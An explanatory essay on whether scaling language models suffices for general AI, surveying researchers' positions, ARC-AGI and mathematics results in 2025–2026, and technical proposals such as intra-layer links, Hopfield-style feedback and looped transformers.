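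Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models are a dead end. He argued that they imitate what people write, have no goal in the world by which to discover their mistakes, and stop learning when training ends. Because they depend on human text, he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, much as search overtook human expertise in computer chess. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems addresses part of his objection, since a proof checker provides a goal and a way to test whether the model has met it, but it doesn't address the point that learning stops after training.

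Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company, called data "the fossil fuel of AI" in a 2024 talk that MacKenzie quotes. In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that he doubted a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His main worry is that models generalize less well than people. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours and has the better career.

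Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models, which predict how a situation will change. One of his arguments against language models concerns errors. If every token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

Yann LeCun argues that a language model's errors compound as its answer gets longer. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, a 10,000-token answer has about a 0.005% chance of being correct. Models now write correct arguments of that length, so the assumption of independent errors must be wrong. A model can correct its earlier mistakes, and a checker can catch those that remain. LeCun's argument about the limits of learning from text has held up better. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second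 through the eyes, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. The largest models are trained on about as much text, but the child has learned how objects move, which text describes poorly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples but fail on very different ones, and that reliable reasoning needs explicit rules and variables. He sees the success of models that write and run code as support for this view, because programming languages are symbolic systems. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, objects to measuring progress by skill at particular tasks, because such skill shows little intelligence if it took enormous practice to acquire. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead.

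| | Size claim | Recipe claim | Compute claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | No, size is one ingredient | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis | Unlikely | Possible, but probably one or two breakthroughs short | Yes |
| Sutton | No | No | Yes |
| Sutskever | No | No | In part: research needs a lot, but not the most |
| LeCun | No | No | Not his argument |
| Marcus | No | Only with symbolic components | No |
| Chollet | No | Doubtful | No |

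### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known figure against scaling comes from a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The wording leaves it unclear which claim they rejected. Respondents who counted reinforcement learning and long reasoning as current approaches were rejecting the recipe claim, while those who thought of bigger pretraining runs were rejecting only the size claim. The sample was also not random, and the survey predates almost all the results described below.

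In a survey run in April and May 2026 and published in June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. These dates are compatible with every position in the table, because 20 years leaves time for new designs as well as bigger models. The panel answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of the summer and autumn.

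Those breakthroughs led Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, to shorten his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which models excel, because a researcher can try a change and measure whether training improves. He also argues that models that automate this work would then find whatever present systems lack.

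Unlike the recipe claim, Patel's argument doesn't require today's design to reach human-like ability, only to be good enough at research to discover its successor. As evidence that the process has begun, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the second step. In a conversation published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself many times over on a roughly fixed stock of computation and data. Patel's summary gives Erdil's probability that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029 as around 20%, and his median date for full automation as 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, thinks such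 self-improvement is more than 50% likely and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear as research accelerates. They disagree mainly about how much improved methods can achieve without more hardware, so Erdil's doubts rest on something close to the compute claim.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organizations change will determine AI's effects. On their view, a model could pass every laboratory test years before it did most people's work.

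### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make memorized knowledge useless. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle.

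The GPT models' low scores on the first version of the test counted against the claim that scaling alone is enough. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and even GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%. Reasoning models then solved most of it within months.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | 88% | about $4,500 |
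| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% | under $1 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The o3 preview was trained on public ARC puzzles, so its score partly reflects preparation for the format. But the cost of a similar score on the first version of the test fell almost 400-fold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models only search blindly at great expense.

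ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how few actions it takes.

ARC Prize runs models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own interface to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The costs below are for a whole run.

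| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Claude is ahead in the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, achieved in an adapted setup, isn't comparable with Claude's 79%. Constantin (2026) is harsher in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The title goes too far, because the adapted setup contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model remember its own thoughts, as human players do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the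 standard setup. With retained reasoning, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

Still, the memory comes from a program around the network, so these scores are evidence for the recipe claim and not for the size claim. In the standard runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at a medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The medium run cost $48,000, and the maximum run cost little more than half that because it needed fewer moves. With the adapted setup, the reasoning setting made almost no difference.

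ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track their state. As far as the published setup shows, nobody built a symbolic component into the run, so the behaviour counts against the view that a network can't produce such rules by itself. Marcus could still fairly take it as a sign that symbols matter.

The annual ARC contest is a useful check on the compute claim. Entrants submit systems that run offline on a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. Cheap systems can therefore do well on problems of a known kind. However, their running costs exclude any computation used beforehand for training,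 and nobody expects them to do other kinds of work, such as writing a legal brief.

### Open problems in mathematics

The 2026 results in mathematics are harder to explain as preparation for a test, because there were no existing answers to prepare from. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. Under the conjecture, any network of points and links that stays connected whichever single link is removed has a collection of closed loops that together cover every link exactly twice.

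In September an internal OpenAI model answered the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The model found such a breakdown for a fluid under an external force, which the official problem statement allows. Patel reports that the model took 88 hours. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, recounts that a day earlier Tristan Buckmaster, working outside OpenAI, had announced a similar breakdown for the simpler Euler equations, found with Levent Alpöge, and had made serious allegations of misconduct against the company. AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in the autumn.

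These proofs refute the argument that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. They don't support the size claim, because the models also reasoned at length and had practised on problems with checkable answers. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects more narrowly that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that this makes the achievement more striking, since the models solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. The two points are compatible. Braverman (2026), a Princeton mathematician, responds to the new proofs in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* by asking what people should want from mathematics, and sees a continuing role for them in deciding which mathematics deserves attention.

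Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, but Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared, which suggests that the change in method helped beyond mathematics.

### Learning from few examples

*Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) reports that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person learns language from hearing or reading about one hundred million, a difference of five orders of magnitude. A person would need some 240,000 years to read as much as the model.

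People also learn by looking and touching, which might account for some of the difference. Ganguli doubts that it accounts for most of it, because seeing more scenes does little to explain how people got from Newton to Einstein in ten generations. He suspects that teaching explains more. Adults put lessons in order and children choose their own experiments, whereas language models learn by predicting the next word in random sentences from the internet. Better training can save data, but the fivefold saving that Konwoo Kim's team achieved is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

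This comparison treats the model as a newborn, but a trained model facing something new is more like an adult. The evidence on how efficiently trained models learn has changed quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so in small, turn-based worlds a trained model can already learn as efficiently as a person. That result does not cover larger worlds, and Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still lists the speed at which people master an unfamiliar video game among the main differences from current AI. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by 2027.

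Ganguli also points to errors that no human would make. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can completely fool an image classifier, and language models have similar weaknesses. These failures suggest that a network can reach the right answers in a very different way from a person, and so can fail where we wouldn't expect a person with the same record to fail.

### Learning on the job

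A new employee gets better over months, but a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, and it doesn't carry what it learns in one task into the next unless something stores it. Patel argued for a year and a half that this made models much less useful at work than their test scores implied.

The usual remedy is to give the model notes and a long history to read. Between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups, better memory raised the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Amodei thinks broad training and a long enough text to read may provide most of what a job requires, without changing the model's parameters. Sutton regards this as a substitute for learning, because what the model reads doesn't affect what it can do once the text is removed.

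The experiment supports Amodei's position for tasks that last as long as a game. It doesn't show whether the same holds for a year-long job, whose history would be far longer than a model can read at once and whose summary would have to leave things out. Written notes also work less well for learning a skill, such as playing the violin, than for remembering a client's preferences. Some researchers want networks that keep changing their parameters in use, which would mean giving up part of the current approach.

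### Open-ended tasks

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Patel is optimistic about AI but agrees that this gap exists today. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor", and he considers AI worse than humans at almost everything.

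Two older measurements show how much results depend on the way a tester frames the work. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. Two months earlier, the Remote Labor Index had tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects, many of them in design, animation and video. The best agent produced work that a client would accept for 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved greatly since, so both numbers are out of date, but the contrast fits what Patel reports from experience.

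Whether the gap will last is disputed. Cindy Wu argues that the hard part of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that a model can't game, and that Patel takes this step for granted. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as loss on unseen text, and that methods invented for one of them tend to work elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating pictures. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. Wu's objection still has force for work like video editing, where two competent people may disagree about which version is better. Lower loss helps with such work only indirectly, and no one has shown how much.

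### Physical skill

AI lags furthest behind humans in controlling robots. In October 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry, using a model trained on over 10,000 hours of robot data. Two years later, Erdil forecasts that AI will be able to control robots for such simple tasks at roughly human speed by 2027, so he evidently thinks it can't do so yet. The Forecasting Research Institute left physical work out of its milestone.

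One explanation for robots' weaker physical skill is that the internet holds trillions of words but very few records of what a hand felt and did. If so, scaling could solve the problem once companies had collected enough data. LeCun's figures cast doubt on this. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, not vastly more than the robot model's 10,000, yet can cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects. The child's hours are far more varied, and evolution had already prepared the child's body and brain. But if hours of experience were the main shortage, robots should be closer to small children than they are. The case for a different design therefore looks strongest in physical skill.

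### Whether vast computation is unavoidable

The brain also provides evidence on the compute claim. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second is enough to perform the brain's tasks. Twenty years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for GPT-6 Astra, about 1,500 times the twenty-year total.

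Carlsmith's figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. Still, it suggests that a learner with the right starting point could reach human ability with far less computation than leading developers now use. Finding that starting point might itself take enormous computation, so someone who accepts Sutton's argument can grant that the brain is efficient and still expect the best results to come from the largest computers. The brain also runs on 20 watts, as Ganguli notes, while training a language model takes tens of megawatts. But a model, unlike a brain, can be copied, so a company can train it once and then run it for a billion people.

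### What changed along with scale

Even if a model could do everything a person can, the argument over whether scaling alone is enough would continue, because outsiders wouldn't know what had produced the result. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. Companies disclose even less about design. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may be transformers much like those of 2020, or may contain changes that critics of scaling have recommended for years.

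In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of open model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs per run. Newer data cut the computation needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 12, and newer models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. By this measure, a good deal of the progress in those years came from choosing and cleaning text rather than from scale.

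The result may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han point out that small networks have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large ones can absorb it. They also think that better designs mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and limiting memory use. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says that many innovations follow the pattern Hans Gundlach's team found with the transformer, and that some of them even do harm in small runs. The gain from such an innovation can't be meaningfully divided between design and scale, because each is worth little without the other.

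OpenAI's recent record has the same problem. Larger runs could explain the acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured in its pretraining loss, but so could AI that improves AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Distinguishing these explanations would require training the old design at the new scale, which no company has a commercial reason to pay for.

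## Links within a layer and feedback loops

The units in an ordinary layer compute side by side and don't exchange signals. In an article published in the journal *Patterns* in April 2025, Wang and Fan propose linking some of them, so that a unit also receives the output of another unit in its own layer. These links divide the layer into levels, and the number of levels is the network's height. Wang and Fan also propose adding feedback loops, which return signals to units that have already computed an output.

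One reason Wang and Fan give is that chip components are approaching the scale of atoms, which they expect to limit the size of the models that chips can run. They also object that transformers need very large amounts of data, and that adding layers doesn't always help. They cite work by Ankit Goyal and colleagues in which a wide network with 12 layers performed about as well as a deep one with 30. Finally, they find it plausible that artificial networks should be three-dimensional because the brain is.

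Most of the recent growth in training computation has come from larger budgets, so a limit on chipmaking would slow it less than Wang and Fan suggest. They also say little about how links within a layer would reduce the need for data. A network's shape in space can't matter by itself, since only the connections affect what it computes. Wang and Fan make a similar point, that wrapping a row of units into a grid changes nothing essential. The brain's wiring is a better argument for these links than its shape. In *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, Park, Zhang and Choe (2025) point out that neurons in the visual cortex connect to others in the same area, and that standard image classifiers have no counterpart to these connections.

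### How a link works

Let g₁ and g₂ be the weighted sums that two units receive from the previous layer. With a link from unit 1 to unit 2, their outputs are

f₁ = max(0, g₁)

f₂ = max(0, g₂ − f₁)

While unit 1 is off, f₁ is zero and unit 2 behaves like an ordinary unit. When unit 1 is on, unit 2 computes max(0, g₂ − g₁) instead. If g₁ = 2x and g₂ = x + 1, the output of unit 2 without the link starts rising at x = −1 and never stops. With the link, it rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The linked pair bends the line in three places, one more than two unlinked units can. A linked unit can even compute XOR by itself, with g₁ = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and g₂ = x₁ + x₂.

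The count of straight pieces grows accordingly. If the signals entering a layer have P pieces, unit 1 can add one bend in each, or P in all. Subtracting f₁ from g₂ then gives unit 2 a sum with up to 2P pieces, so unit 2 can add 2P bends. A third unit in the chain could add 4P, and a chain of H units could add (2ᴴ − 1)P. Fan and colleagues prove that a network with one input, K layers and W such chains in each layer produces at most

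((2ᴴ − 1)W + 1)ᴷ

pieces. With six units per layer and two layers, an unlinked network can produce at most 7² = 49 pieces. Linking the units in pairs makes W = 3 and H = 2, and the maximum rises to 10² = 100. Fan and colleagues construct two-layer networks linked in pairs that reach their bound. For longer chains the bound is less informative. A single layer with one chain of six has a bound of 64 pieces, but their construction for a chain in which each unit receives only the output of the one before it gives 22.

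More pieces let a network match a more complicated curve but, as with extra layers, they don't show what it will learn. The two-layer network in the example has 61 weights and biases, too few to place 100 pieces independently, so many of the bends must depend on one another. Training may not find a useful arrangement, and extra bends can fit noise. Fan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, which found that deep networks of rectified units have surprisingly few activation patterns, the combinations of on and off units that create separate pieces.

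The bound also compares linked networks with plain ones, which lack a transformer's attention and skip connections. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) compared designs by their power to change how loops are linked in three-dimensional space. By this measure, skip connections and attention were equally powerful, and both were stronger than plain layers whose units never lower their output as their input rises. Plain layers were as powerful as the other two when their units' output could both rise and fall as the input rose. Ren and Lim didn't study linked units, but a linked pair can respond this way, as the example shows. Links may therefore mainly give plain networks an ability that transformers already have.

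### Height compared with depth

Unit 2 can't compute its output until unit 1 has finished, so a linked pair takes two steps, as two layers would. An ordinary network can copy the pair by computing f₁ in one layer, passing g₂ along, and subtracting in the next. In the XOR example, the link does the subtraction that the output layer did in the ordinary network. This suggests that height is a form of depth in which some parameters serve two purposes.

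Fan and colleagues accept that one can expand a linked network into a much deeper ordinary one, but reply that the expanded version would need many times more parameters, because a linked unit's output serves both its neighbour and the next layer. They also argue that depth and height work differently. A new layer takes the previous layer's output and applies another affine transformation (a weighted sum plus a bias) and another max(0, z). A link acts as a gate, with the state of unit 1 determining which one of two affine transformations unit 2 applies. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2023), a forerunner of the *Patterns* article, calls height a parallel mechanism and depth a compositional one.

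The gating argument doesn't really distinguish links within a layer from depth, because each unit in an ordinary deep network also applies a single affine transformation to the input for any given combination of on and off units below it. Links within a layer can also reproduce the clearest example of composition, Telgarsky's repeated folding of an interval. Fan and colleagues prove that one layer of height s can fold the interval s times if each unit can receive the outputs of all the earlier ones, though ten folds still take ten steps in order.

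The advantage in pieces disappears if networks are compared by steps instead of layers. Two layers of three linked pairs contain twelve units and take four steps. Four ordinary layers of three use the same number of units and steps, but can produce up to 4⁴ = 256 pieces instead of 100, with 46 parameters instead of 61. This holds in general because (W + 1)ᴴ is never smaller than (2ᴴ − 1)W + 1.

Links preserve width. Each unit in a linked layer receives everything the previous layer produced, while the four-layer version passes all its information through three units at a time. Wang and Fan cite proofs that a network needs a certain minimum width to approximate functions with many inputs and outputs. A link also requires only one addition, whereas a new layer of the same width needs a full table of weights. But less arithmetic doesn't guarantee a faster answer if the units have to wait. Wang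 and Fan acknowledge that extra dimensions may increase complexity and latency, making both training and use slower. They hope for a "sweet spot" in which the benefits outweigh the delay on certain tasks.

The same trade-off appears in a follow-up by Li, Fan and Zeng (2026), *Efficient Approximation to Analytic and Lᵖ functions by Height-Augmented ReLU Networks*. For one class of very smooth functions, they prove that about N layers with N levels each are enough to make the error shrink exponentially as N grows. An earlier result for ordinary networks needed about N² layers, and much wider ones. But working through N levels in each of N layers also takes about N² steps, so the links save units and parameters but not time. They suggest that such rates could improve scaling curves. This goes well beyond what they prove, because nobody knows whether predicting text resembles approximating a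 smooth function.

### The experiments

Fan and colleagues compared linked networks with ordinary ones of the same width and depth, and with ordinary ones that had an extra layer. Their simplest test used five polynomials, from x² + x up to one of degree six. They trained the networks on 1,000 noisy points between −3 and 3 and tested them on points from −4 to 4. The table shows how much lower the linked network's squared error was.

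| Degree | Compared with the same depth | Compared with one more layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 38% |
| 3 | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% |
| 5 | 26% | 4% |
| 6 | 9% | 1% |

Adding another layer closed most of the gap for four of the five polynomials, which fits the view that links act like partial depth. None of the networks did well beyond the training range on the hardest polynomial, where the linked network's typical error was about 550 and the deeper network's was 554.

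On five tabular datasets, where the task was to predict a number such as a house price or a store's sales, links within a layer cut the error by 3% to 50% compared with an ordinary network of the same depth. The largest cut was on Boston house prices, a set of only 506 records, and adding a layer to the ordinary network instead achieved most of it. On electricity consumption, the ordinary networks with and without the extra layer have the same error to seven digits, which is probably a copying mistake.

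Ten more datasets were used for classification. Fan and colleagues report the results as percentages, but on the smaller datasets these correspond to whole numbers of cases if a tenth of the data was used for testing.

| Data | Test cases | Right with links | Right without, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| Ionosphere | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| Breast cancer | 57 | 56 | 55 |
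| Banknotes | 135 | 135 | 133 |
| Mobile phone prices | 200 | 185 | 183 |
| Motor faults | 340 | 335 | 331 |

In the breast cancer test, for example, the reported gain from 96.5% to 98.2% comes from classifying one more patient correctly. A different random start could reverse differences this small, and Fan and colleagues don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs. Still, the linked networks did better on all the polynomials and all fifteen tabular datasets, which would be unlikely if the comparison was fair and the links had no effect.

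For images, Fan and colleagues compared their network with ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 18 layers and skip connections. They divided the channels of each layer into two halves, added the output of one half to the other, and reduced the number of learned filters. On ImageNet, they compared it with DY-ResNet-10 instead.

| Test | Network | Accuracy | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
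| CIFAR-100 | Linked | 75.34% | 6.55 million | 511 million |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.61% | 11.2 million | 611 million |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Linked | 46.60% | 5.07 million | 656 million |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 42.51% | 11.2 million | 757 million |
| ImageNet | Linked | 66.7% | 7.0 million | – |
| ImageNet | DY-ResNet-10 | 67.7% | 18.6 million | – |

The number of parameters fell by 42% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on Tiny-ImageNet, but computation fell by only 16% and 13%. A filter with few parameters can still take a lot of computation because it is applied across the whole picture. Training and running costs depend mainly on computation, so the smaller reduction matters more.

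The image tests also lack an important control, the same slimmed-down network without links. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 may have had more parameters than it needed. On Tiny-ImageNet, Fan and colleagues left out the usual rotated and shifted copies of the training pictures to save memory, so the smaller network may have done better because it overfitted less. They give no ImageNet result for an ordinary ResNet-18, so that test doesn't show what the links contributed.

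The largest linked network in these image tests had 7 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 58,000 times as many. Fan and colleagues tested nothing at the scale of a language model. The *Patterns* article adds no experiments, but in *AI Rethought* (2025), the announcement from his university, RPI, Wang says the framework "not only boosts efficiency but also unlocks practical opportunities." Neither benefit has yet been shown for large models.

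Park and colleagues provide independent evidence that links within a layer can help. They sent the output of an image layer back into the same layer one, three or five times, using the same weights each time. On greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, average accuracy over five runs rose from 49.95% without the loop to 56.26%, 58.09% and 58.62%, with the same number of parameters throughout. But every pass adds computation, and Park and colleagues describe extra passes as equivalent to deeper layers, which supports the comparison with depth. They kept the network very small to isolate the effect, so its accuracy is far below what larger networks reach.

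### Links between neighbouring tokens

Li and colleagues count Canon layers, introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), as a use of links within a layer. Canon layers add to each token's vector a weighted mix of the vectors at nearby positions, typically the token itself and the three before it. In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, and it uses a lot of computation even to reach an adjacent token. Even a simple version of Canon layers with fixed, random weights noticeably improved results.

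Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. To predict "Lovelace" next, an early attention layer can copy information about "Ada" into the position of the first "Lovelace", and a later layer can then look for a position carrying it. A Canon layer can do the copying without attention. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a sequel that applies the design to larger models, describes this example as only an illustration. Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the gain on multi-step reasoning questions.

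Canon layers, however, mix vectors that are already available for every token, so no unit depends on the output of a neighbour in the same layer, and training can still process all the tokens at once. They therefore don't add height in Fan's sense, and their success is weak evidence that chains like g₂ − f₁ would help.

### Feedback and the Hopfield network

Wang and Fan's model for feedback is a memory network that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. In its usual form, each unit has the value +1 or −1 and a link to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions. To store a set of patterns, one gives the link between units i and j the weight

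wᵢⱼ = the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all stored patterns p

The weight is positive if the two units mostly agree in the patterns and negative if they mostly differ. Each state s of the network then has an energy:

E = −(the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units)

To recall a pattern, the network updates one unit at a time. Each unit adds up the signals wᵢⱼsⱼ from the others and takes the value +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each change lowers the energy, and the number of states is finite, so the network must eventually settle.

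Suppose five units store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1), and the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1). The weights from the first four units to the last are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its unit's value gives four signals of +1, which total +4, so the last unit switches to +1. This restores the pattern and lowers the energy from −2 to −10. The other four units don't change, because the totals they receive already have the same signs as their values. If three of the five units had been wrong, the network would have settled on the pattern's opposite, which has the same energy.

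Storing more patterns makes recall less reliable because they all share the same weights. In a network of N units with P random patterns, the pattern being recalled contributes a signal of about N to each unit, while the others add random interference of about √(NP). Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that recall breaks down when P exceeds about 0.14N. A network of a thousand units can therefore store about 140 patterns, using nearly 500,000 weights.

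Later versions of the Hopfield network, with other energy functions, can store far more patterns. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that one update of such a version is the same calculation as transformer attention. The current state is the query, and the stored patterns supply the keys and values. Each attention head in a transformer therefore performs one step of Hopfield-style recall, rather than repeating the update until the result settles.

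### Phase transitions as a conjecture

Wang and Fan believe that feedback would improve memory and that networks with many links and loops would also undergo phase transitions, sudden changes like water turning into ice. They think these transitions would let a network pass from uncertainty to confidence, much as a person moves from confusion to clarity. *Beyond Deep Learning* supports the idea with the Ising model of magnetism, which has no phase transition when its elements form a line but has one when they form a two-dimensional grid.

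The *Patterns* article has no experiments to support these conjectures. It doesn't specify which quantity should change suddenly in a trained network, what should trigger the change, or which task should become easier. Its notion of a loop is also so broad that it includes diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and Mamba, a design that compresses its earlier input into a memory of fixed size. A sudden change is not by itself a sign of intelligence. The Hopfield network has a sharp transition at its storage limit, where its memory fails.

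Experiments by other researchers provide only limited support for feedback. Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, added weak backward connections to AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.5% to 94.6% without further training. They chose the connections by measuring how much one unit's activity helped to predict another's, and shuffling the feedback weights ruined the result. But they measured this on the complete labelled data, apparently including the test pictures, so the feedback may have carried information about the right answers, which makes the gain weak evidence for feedback.

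*Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture* (2026) studies a method for training networks that settle into a low-energy state, as Hopfield's does. More elaborate links within the layer helped in a single-layer network, but in another comparison, a network with more elaborate links did worse than networks with simpler links or none.

### Feedback in transformers

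Feedback has a clearer purpose in language models because, without it, results from the upper layers return to the lower ones only through the written token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) argues that access to the upper layers' vectors could let later tokens reuse results that the model would otherwise have to recompute at a lower layer. *Turbo Connection* (2026) proposes direct connections from the higher layers of one token to the lower layers of the next. This avoids the circular dependency created by sending the signal back to the same token, which would require the model to run its layers several times for each token.

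Feedback from higher layers to lower ones mainly slows training. An ordinary transformer passes all the tokens of a training text through each layer together, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 100 sequential steps in a model with 100 layers. If the bottom layer needs the top layer's result for the previous token, the same text can take 100,000 steps. Dividing the text into groups of 50 tokens and sending feedback only between groups would reduce this to 2,000 steps, still 20 times as many as without feedback. Larger groups would make training faster but allow less frequent feedback.

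## Running the same layers several times

A looped network passes all the tokens through a block of layers together, then through the same block again with the same parameters. Each token's result returns to the lower layers for that same token, so later tokens don't have to wait for earlier ones.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model of this kind called Huginn. It works in four steps:

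1. Two input layers turn the tokens into vectors, e.
2. A state s₀, with one vector for each token, starts as random numbers.
3. A block R of four layers computes a new state from the old state and the input, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). This step repeats r times.
4. Two output layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

A common method for finding square roots has the same structure. It starts with a guess s for the square root of x and repeatedly replaces s with (s + x/s)/2. For x = 2 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.417 and 1.41422, after which they barely change. The rule uses x at every step, and without it the guesses would not move towards the right root. Huginn's block receives e on every pass for the same reason.

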